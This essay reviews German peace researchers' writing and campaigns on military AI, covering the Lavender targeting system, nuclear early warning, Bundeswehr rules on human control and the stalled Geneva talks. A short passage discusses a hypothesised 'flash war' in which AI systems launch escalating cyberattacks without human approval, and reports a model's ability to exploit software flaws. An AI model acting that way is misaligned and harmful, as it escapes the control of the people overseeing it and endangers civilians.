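In *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg*, their introduction to the magazine's articles, Kreowski and Lye (2021) trace military AI to the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American programme that ran from 1983 to 1992. The Pentagon's research agency spent at least 500 million dollars on it, partly in response to a Japanese computer project. The agency wanted an assistant for fighter pilots, a system for directing naval battles and self-driving land vehicles. The results were disappointing, and the government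 cut the budget at the end of the 1980s. Kreowski and Lye point out that usable systems of all three kinds now exist, and that breakthroughs usually take much longer than people expect. This is a useful warning against dismissing a weapon because its first version failed. They are less convincing when they call the beginnings of AI in 1956 rather peaceful, since the same agency was funding much of the field by the mid-1960s.

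The dossier had five articles. Thomas Reinhold described what AI can do for armed forces and what new difficulties this creates for arms control. In the magazine, he also called on computer scientists, his own profession, to take responsibility for controlling such weapons if they develop them. He has since worked on this himself, most recently as a co-author of the yearbook by Daase, Diehl and colleagues (2025), *Neue Realitäten in der globalen Sicherheit durch KI*.

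Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, wrote about Silicon Valley and warned that people easily lose control when they use AI systems, which raises ethical and legal problems in war. Lye's article in the magazine described how American intelligence agencies and armed forces had begun to keep their enormous collections of data on the servers of commercial companies such as Amazon. This business was worth billions, and in Lye's view the companies both made AI-supported warfare feasible and promoted it.

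Pletsch wrote about soldiers who work alongside partly autonomous weapons, a subject that had only recently attracted much attention. An accident in the 2003 Iraq war shows why the subject matters. An American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew, who were at least formally in control throughout, had about a minute to decide. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

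Marischka, who works for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), examined how German research institutes help to develop image recognition for military purposes. Such software can look very accurate in a laboratory and still mislead its users, because most things in a landscape are not targets. Suppose that it examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. If it recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers, it reports 95 real launchers and 99 false ones. More than half of its alarms are wrong. (These figures are illustrative.)

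In the last article, Kreowski and Lye described the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project for a fighter aircraft that flies with a group of drones and shares data with them. Its planners want AI in every part of the system. In a later study of AI in FCAS, IMI (2023) explains that this is hard because real military training data are often secret or too scarce, so developers generate artificial data, and because the trained software sometimes detects objects that don't exist. In 2025 the project stalled because Dassault and Airbus could not agree on who should lead it.

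Kreowski and Lye acknowledge that they had no overall picture of what states and alliances were planning, and little information on armies and navies. They also doubted that software could make sense of the huge amounts of sensor data, and wondered whether armies were searching it for information it didn't contain.

### Is "autonomous" the right word?

Kreowski (2018) doubts the term "autonomous weapons". In a Berlin talk, *Wie autonom sind sogenannte autonome Waffen*, he gave a demanding definition: an autonomous system must itself interpret the information it has gathered and decide what to do next without direct human intervention. He linked American interest in such systems to the Pentagon's high personnel costs.

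The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives onto radar transmitters, hardly meets this definition. It compares a signal with stored patterns, and it would be odd to claim that it understands what a radar means. Kreowski and Lye argued more generally in 2021 that a computer can only do what formal rules can express, and that such rules cannot capture war as they can arithmetic or chess.

That is true, but a program that plays Go better than any human is also bound by formal rules. We therefore can't infer from the theoretical limits of computing whether software can find a tank, or how often it will mistake a bus for one.

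Calling a weapon "autonomous" makes it sound cleverer than it is and can draw attention away from the people who programmed and deployed it. But critics who reserve the word for machines with real understanding would come close to the 2018 German paper that required self-awareness, and almost no existing weapon would qualify. Sauer avoids this problem by putting "autonomy" in quotation marks and writing about autonomy *in* weapons. This approach is better for a treaty because it focuses on which steps of an attack happen without a person and leaves the philosophical questions aside.

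### The weapon or the arms economy

Marischka focuses mainly on who finances new technology. In his article for FIfF's magazine, which Kreowski and Lye summarise, he argued that a new technology needs funding long before it makes a profit. In civilian business, venture capitalists provide this funding and accept that many of their companies will fail. In the arms business, he argued, the risk largely disappears because the state supports the companies with taxpayers' money.

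The sums have grown since then. In June 2025, investors led by Spotify founder Daniel Ek put 600 million euros into Helsing, the German manufacturer of the HX-2 attack drone. Marischka probably overstates how safe such investments are, because a ministry can always buy from a competitor. But he is right that governments are the only important customers, so their announcements about future spending attract private investment years before a parliament approves a particular weapon.

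If this is the source of the danger, banning one class of weapon leaves most of it in place. Kreowski and Lye lean towards the same view in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Dienst des Militärs*, writing that armies introduce new systems, with or without AI, as soon as they expect an advantage. But it is hard to see how diplomats could use this analysis, because a treaty needs a definable object and "the arms economy" is not one. The criticism is more useful in domestic politics, where it can influence budgets and research policy.

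On research policy, other peace researchers only partly agree. Many German universities have a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a commitment to do research only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 FIfF's magazine printed a declaration from a congress on these clauses, titled "Fit for war? Capable of peace!" (FIfF-Kommunikation 2024, contents). The 2026 Friedensgutachten argues that universities should be allowed to keep such clauses, and that banning them or obliging researchers to work with the Bundeswehr would be counterproductive. But it also recommends supporting civilian research on security and defence, and that Germany and Europe build up their own key AI skills for the sake of digital sovereignty. Marischka, by contrast, is concerned about what German institutes already contribute to military technology.

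The journal published a study by Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2021) that used LinkedIn career data to examine how knowledge moves when people change jobs. They treat the link between civilian and military research as something to measure. In the journal's last issue of 2021, Riebe and Reuter (2021) reported in *Neue Technologien und Resilienz* on an online conference where scientists discussed arms control with diplomats and members of the Bundeswehr.

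### Nuclear early warning

Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann, longtime German AI researchers, worry most about accidental nuclear war, the fear that led to FIfF's founding. In the 2021 magazine they argued that nothing had changed since 1984, with warning times still short and large software systems still full of errors, except that the public now took far less notice. They returned to the subject in FIfF-Kommunikation in 2023, in a set of articles on science for peace.

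AI can evaluate radar and satellite data for signs of a nuclear attack faster than people can. But nobody has recordings of a real one, so developers would have to train the software on simulations, and it might fail in a situation that no one thought to simulate. Officers would then have a few minutes to contradict a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Better software could also prevent some false alarms by comparing more sensors, so the effect on the total risk is uncertain. But even a small increase in risk would matter more than many failures of a battlefield drone, because the possible damage is so great.

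An early-warning computer is a decision-support system, so even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't limit the software used to warn those people of an attack.

Bläsius developed the argument in his February 2026 book, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg*. A review published by IMI (2026) quotes his central claim that if the probability of an event remains above zero, the event will certainly happen eventually.

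Mathematically, this holds only if the yearly risk does not shrink too quickly. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is 0.99 to the power of *n*. That chance falls to about 60 per cent after 50 years and eventually approaches zero, as Bläsius says. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance that a war ever happens is only about 2 per cent, even though the risk never reaches zero. War is certain to happen eventually only if the yearly risks add up to infinity, which they do when the risk stays constant.

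The correction helps his political case, because it shows that reducing the risk is worthwhile even if nobody can eliminate it. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, a war becomes more likely than not after 69 years, compared with almost 700 years at 0.1 per cent.

According to the review, Bläsius warns more about the present arms build-up and the escalation it could cause than about AI itself. He is therefore closer to Altmann's concern with stability than to a campaign against a particular machine. He also describes a "flash war" on the internet, in which AI systems detect a cyberattack, imitate it and set off a chain of ever stronger attacks.

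Marischka thought this fear realistic when Anthropic presented its model Mythos a few weeks after the book appeared. The company reported that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software used by banks, power grids and governments. Epoch AI's "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit flaws but found the practical gain in finding them unclear. Mythos makes the individual attacks in Bläsius's scenario more plausible. But a flash war would also require governments or companies to let such systems launch attacks without human approval, and Mythos is not evidence that any have done so.

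### Gaza and a warning from 2021

Articles on AI targeting in Gaza or Ukraine are hard to find in the journal's issues from 2022 to 2026, though it may well have printed some. The discussion is much easier to follow in neighbouring publications. Marischka used Ukraine and Israel to show how war speeds up the development of AI. His examples went beyond weapons to Israeli entrepreneurs who circulated AI-generated videos of hostages and offered chatbots to explain the war to children. In the left-wing journal *Prokla*, Weber, a sociologist of technology in Paderborn, compared AI-supported killing in Gaza with the American "war on terror".

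The reports from Gaza can also be used to test Schwarz's warning that people easily lose control when they use AI. In November 2023 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Habsora ("The Gospel"), a system the Israeli army used to identify targets for bombing on a large scale. His account rested mainly on statements from current and former members of the military, according to IMI (2024). In April 2024 he reported on a second system, Lavender. It searches surveillance data for patterns and marks people as possible fighters of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024).

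Abraham's sources told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, that about one in ten identifications was wrong, and that officers often spent 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. At that error rate, up to 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with six years at 20 minutes each. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were tools to help analysts, who must check each target independently.

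If Abraham's sources are right, Schwarz's warning has held up well. Lavender belongs at the third level of Sharkey's scale, where a person approves each target, but approving a target in 20 seconds involves little control. Verfassungsblog reports that human rights organisations and the Red Cross fear gaps in responsibility, and that officers may come to treat approval as routine.

Commanders decided how many errors to accept and how little time to spend on each name, so "losing control" doesn't quite describe what happened. They could have demanded 20 minutes on each name and attacked fewer people. The software made it possible to produce so many targets, but people chose to use it that way, which matters to anyone who wants to hold someone responsible.

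Her attention to Silicon Valley and Lye's to cloud computing also look justified. In September 2025, after the press reported that an Israeli military unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company cut off some services to the unit, a limit that no arms-control treaty contained.

The Asser Institute (2024), a centre for international law in The Hague, stresses that Habsora and Lavender are decision-support systems, which are technically different from autonomous weapons. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher there, wants experts to spend less time on abstract discussions of future AI and more on systems already in use. FIfF's magazine had made much the same point about Project Maven four years earlier.

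In a position paper printed in FIfF's magazine in 2024, IMI, FIfF and a working group on armed drones proposed that states outlaw targeted killing with the support of systems like Lavender as a war crime (IMI 2024). Since the proposal concerns a practice, it avoids the dispute over which weapons are autonomous. It would be difficult to enforce, though. The laws of war allow armies to attack enemy fighters, so prosecutors would have to show what made a particular killing criminal, and a government could reply that an officer had checked the target and made the decision.

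## What part has this milieu played in German campaigns against killer robots?

People from FIfF, the journal and the peace groups have taken part in most German campaigns against armed drones and autonomous weapons. They wrote open letters, organised hearings and advised parliament, but there is little evidence that they changed a decision. Germany armed its drones in 2022 and is now buying attack drones that use AI. Since April 2026, the defence ministry's rules have not required human involvement at the moment of firing for some attacks. The states meeting in Geneva have agreed only to keep working on rules until 2028.

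### FIfF against armed drones

FIfF's Cyberpeace campaign, which began in the mid-2010s, is about hacking. FIfF wants governments to give up offensive cyberattacks, disclose the software flaws they find and never answer a cyberattack with conventional weapons. Disclosure is easier to achieve than most arms control demands because Germany could do it without a treaty.

FIfF worked with ten other organisations in the Arbeitskreis gegen bewaffnete Drohnen, a working group against armed drones. In their 2018 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and the SPD had promised a thorough legal and ethical assessment before the Bundestag decided whether to arm the leased Heron TP drone. Kreowski complained in FIfF-Kommunikation that the government had so far provided this only "in homeopathic doses". The working group held its own online hearing on 16 September 2020, before the Bundestag's defence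 committee held one on 5 October.

Kreowski was unimpressed by the committee's hearing. He wrote that supporters of armed drones kept repeating that they would protect soldiers in their camps, but hardly anyone addressed the obvious questions: how many attacks five drones could stop, what would happen if the enemy had air defences, and why protecting soldiers wouldn't later justify autonomous drones if it justified armed ones now. In an open letter on behalf of FIfF's board, he asked members of the Bundestag to vote no.

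The last question has held up best. Kreowski was wrong to write that no German soldier had died in an enemy attack in the previous ten years. Several were killed in Afghanistan in 2011 and another in May 2013. The letter also argued that armed drones were useless for defending Germany, because they probably wouldn't get permission to fly in European airspace and could not survive against working air defences. That was reasonable for the large, slow Heron TP, but the war in Ukraine has since shown how much an army can do in its own country with small, cheap attack drones.

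Kreowski expected the SPD to give in, but in December 2020 its leaders refused to approve the weapons, saying that the public had not debated the matter enough. FIfF had made the same complaint, but so had the churches and many Social Democrats, and there is no evidence that the SPD got it from FIfF.

### The researchers' letter of November 2021

The refusal lasted until the next election. While the SPD, the Greens and the FDP were negotiating a coalition, researchers in AI and computer science sent the parties' leaders and negotiators an open letter dated 1 November 2021. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021) reports that scientists at Oxford initiated the letter and that several FIfF members were among the first to sign. The letter asked the parties to stop the arming of the Bundeswehr's drones and to work towards outlawing (*Ächtung*) both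 armed drones and autonomous weapons.

Their main argument came from preventive arms control. They wrote that every modern remotely controlled armed drone is only a software update away from being fully autonomous, and that nobody could prove the update had taken place. A government can decide not to arm its drones and let others check, but autonomy can be introduced gradually through software that neither the public nor inspectors can see. The signatories therefore wanted to rule out weapons on drones.

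Making a drone autonomous is harder than "only a software update" suggests, because the drone also needs suitable sensors and a program that recognises targets reliably. The verification problem is real, but the proposed solution was very demanding, since dozens of countries would have had to give up armed drones they already had.

In their coalition agreement about three weeks later, the three parties promised to enable the arming of drones, under conditions, and to press for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The letter had failed on its main demand. The second promise can't be credited to it either, since German governments had been making similar ones since 2013.

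### Stop Killer Robots and the policy paper of 2024

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition that has campaigned for a treaty since 2013. The committee for robot arms control that Sharkey and Altmann helped to start was one of its founding members. The campaign's German supporters include Facing Finance, a Berlin organisation that monitors investment in the arms industry, and the Deutsche Friedensgesellschaft – Vereinigte KriegsdienstgegnerInnen (DFG-VK), a pacifist association founded in 1892. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), founded in 1915, has a German section and has helped to steer the campaign internationally.

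In November 2024, Elvin Çetin of DFG-VK and Jennifer Menninger of WILPF published *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, a policy paper comparing the promises in Germany's 2023 guidelines for a "feminist foreign policy" with what German diplomats had done about autonomous weapons. Germany had promised to strengthen humanitarian arms control, to use AI without discrimination and to listen to partners in the Global South.

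They found that the Foreign Office had praised regional conferences in the Philippines, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone without officially attending them. Germany attended a large conference in Vienna in April 2024 but had not endorsed its final declaration. Its submission to the UN secretary-general that May did not mention feminist foreign policy, while Canada's did, although Canada did not support a binding treaty.

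Çetin and Menninger made ten demands, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a national guideline on such weapons, regular talks with civil society, and German support for a UN resolution to start work on a treaty. They also wanted international rules to cover targeting software such as Lavender, even though it isn't an autonomous weapon.

The paper is well documented, and holding a government to its own promises is a sensible tactic, but the timing was very bad. The coalition that had adopted the guidelines collapsed the month the paper was published, and the next government dropped the label "feminist". Germany got a national guideline in 2026, but not the one Çetin and Menninger had in mind.

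### Authors who also campaigned

Kreowski is the clearest example of someone who both wrote for the journal and campaigned. He signed FIfF's letter in 2020 and co-edited Dossier 93 in 2021. Pletsch, who wrote about automation in drones and about soldiers working with machines, is active in DFG-VK. Martin Pilgram, who surveyed war drones for Dossier 89, belongs to the Catholic peace movement pax christi. Marischka's group co-signed the 2024 demand to treat killings based on systems like Lavender as war crimes. Altmann and Sharkey helped found an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and Altmann also gave evidence to the Bundestag.

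The overlap between the journal and the campaigns shows how arguments could pass between them. Showing that those arguments influenced a political decision would require something like a minister's memo, a party's negotiating draft or a politician who names the source. An invitation to a parliamentary hearing comes closest, but it proves only that politicians had the chance to hear the arguments.

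### Parliament and government since 2020

In autumn 2020 the Bundestag's office for technology assessment completed a long report on autonomous weapons, covering the technology, security risks, law, ethics and options for arms control. Researchers at IFSH in Hamburg supplied one of the expert studies behind it, probably the milieu's best-documented contribution to parliamentary work. The report did not commit anyone to a policy, and the Bundestag has voted down an opposition motion for a ban.

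Successive promises of *Ächtung* also became narrower. In 2018 the governing parties rejected autonomous weapons "removed from human control" and wanted to outlaw them worldwide. The 2021 coalition agreement applied only to *lethal* weapons that were *completely* outside human control. The 2025 agreement between the Christian Democrats and the SPD appears to contain no such promise, but lists AI and armed drones among the technologies that the Bundeswehr should introduce.

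The working group's four demands from 2020 have fared as follows.

| Demand | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Do not arm the Heron TP | Bundestag committees approved the missiles in April 2022 |
| Stop the American air base at Ramstein, which relays drone signals | The base remains in use, and the Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two Yemenis in July 2025 |
| Stop the Eurodrone | Airbus received the development contract in February 2022 |
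| Outlaw lethal autonomous weapons | No treaty, and talks continue until 2028 |

The Bundeswehr has meanwhile moved on to loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area and destroy themselves when they hit a target. In 2025 it bought some for trials from the German manufacturers Helsing and Stark. Early in 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved larger orders worth roughly half a billion euros. Stark's Virtus completed its strike tests at the end of August and Helsing's HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026).

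The defence ministry's new rules on artificial intelligence may matter more than these purchases. They took effect on 9 April 2026, but the ministry kept them classified until August. In *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, Fersen (2026) quotes their central statement, that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". According to the ministry, not every use of a weapon requires a person to act, and people may be less involved in air combat or at sea than in a city. Fersen writes for a circle of Social Democrats critical of rearmament, but the wording he quotes is clear enough.

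The ministry considers human judgement sufficient if people understand the system, approve its rules of engagement, review its legality and set the mission's goal, target types, duration and area. By that standard, even a Harpy could count as under human control.

A footnote defines the weapons that Germany wants to outlaw. They must be intended primarily to use lethal force against people alone, and must perceive, assess, decide, act and learn without any human influence or control. Fersen asks which existing or planned device would meet all these conditions. The Harpy would not, because it attacks radars. A small drone that used facial recognition to hunt soldiers would also escape the ban if its software did not keep learning after delivery. The government told the Bundestag in April 2026 that it wanted to ban only fully autonomous systems beyond human control. The footnote's definition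 lets it support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to buy.

The document has divided people who once wrote for the same journal. In July 2026 Sauer and Vanessa Vohs, both at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, welcomed it in "Bye bye, human in the loop". Marischka replied in August that the document contained no clear restrictions, and that such formulations were extremely rare in the literature and, in German, came almost entirely from one of the two authors. Sauer's view fits his focus on which steps of an attack happen without a person. But Marischka is right that a mission framework restricts little if officers may define it as broadly as they like.

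The Bundeswehr (2026) still says publicly that people should make the important decisions and that AI should support them. In September, *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) reported that the government considers the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle and is also pressing for more leeway internationally. In December, Ralf Stegner, whose party, the SPD, is in the government, called for clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's use of autonomous weapons (*Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, 2026).

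### Geneva after the 2026 review conference

The CCW's expert group agreed on a non-binding text in early September 2026, after a night of negotiations in which the United States and Russia pushed for weaker wording. Rohrbach (2026) reports in *Maschine am Abzug* that delegates removed references to ethical standards and human rights, as well as the requirement that a person check AI-generated targets. They also weakened or cut passages on when a state must repeat the legal review of a weapon, for example after a software update. These provisions were central to what German peace researchers had asked for. If a state never has to review an updated weapon, the text leaves the software problem raised in the 2021 letter unsolved.

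The convention's 128 parties then met from 16 to 20 November for their review conference, where seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point* reported 98 supporters of such rules, about three quarters of the convention's parties if all 98 belong to it. Most governments already clearly wanted to act by 2023, when 152 countries including Germany backed the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, but the CCW works by consensus.

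*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the same outcome: states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without any commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while Elke Schwarz, who co-wrote Dossier 93,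 called it a "damp squib outcome".

The deadline keeps the issue on the diplomatic agenda, but Russia and the United States can each still veto the final text. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Çetin and Menninger had already pointed to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Germany has favoured a binding protocol since 2024, but within the CCW. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, the international lawyer Marxsen (2026) urges Germany to press hard for international regulation and notes that states still have to specify what human control means.

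### Objections to the campaigns

Klaus, a German military author, rightly argued in 2022 that the image of the killer robot hides most military AI, which armies use to sort data, plan supplies and advise commanders. But FIfF's magazine had made a similar point about Project Maven two years earlier, and Çetin and Menninger devoted several pages to targeting software. The campaigns keep the "killer robots" slogan because people remember it, but it has probably helped to fix public attention on the kind of weapon that the defence ministry can most easily promise never to buy.

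The philosopher Maciek Zając contends that advocates of a ban have not met their burden of proof. This matters because a ban could lead to more deaths if autonomous weapons turned out to be more accurate than frightened soldiers. FIfF's 2020 letter is open to this criticism because it offered no evidence for its professional judgement that it seemed impossible to write programs that could make lawful decisions to attack. Rohrbach does cite studies in which face recognition worked less well for women and people of colour, but engineers may be able to reduce such errors.

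Altmann's argument about accidental war is harder to dismiss in this way. No one can test two hostile fleets together, so decisive proof might come only from a war, and it would be unreasonable to wait for that. Those who want to deploy the weapons should also have to show that the weapons are safe. Even so, the uncertainty favours a narrow ban over a broad one. Rohrbach herself accepts that autonomous missile defence can protect civilians.

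Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has weakened the campaigns politically more than either author has. The German government now considers AI-supported loitering munitions necessary for credible deterrence, and a country that might have to fight Russia has good reason to want drones that keep working when their radio links are jammed. This is a serious argument against the 2021 letter, which called for a ban on all armed drones. It is weaker against Çetin and Menninger's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Their ban would still allow a drone to finish its attack on a tank after losing contact, although inspectors would struggle to tell whether its software could also attack the crew.

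Jens Hälterlein, a sociologist, asks whether ethical criticism ends up serving the weapons projects it is aimed at. Airbus and the Fraunhofer Society, for example, set up an expert panel on responsible technology for FCAS, the planned European combat aircraft system, and Sauer joined it. Such a panel may improve the design, but it also makes the project easier to defend in parliament. The defence ministry has also adopted the campaigners' term "human control" and then decided that such control does not require a human to intervene.

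However, if critics stay away, ministries and manufacturers alone set the definitions, and a written promise at least gives parliament something to check. The Bundestag research paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), commissioned by a member of parliament, sets out criteria for effective human control, including that people understand the system, can foresee what it will do and can intervene effectively. It treats weapons that have lost their data link as a special case. An HX-2 that completes its attack without a link would be one, since nobody could call it back.
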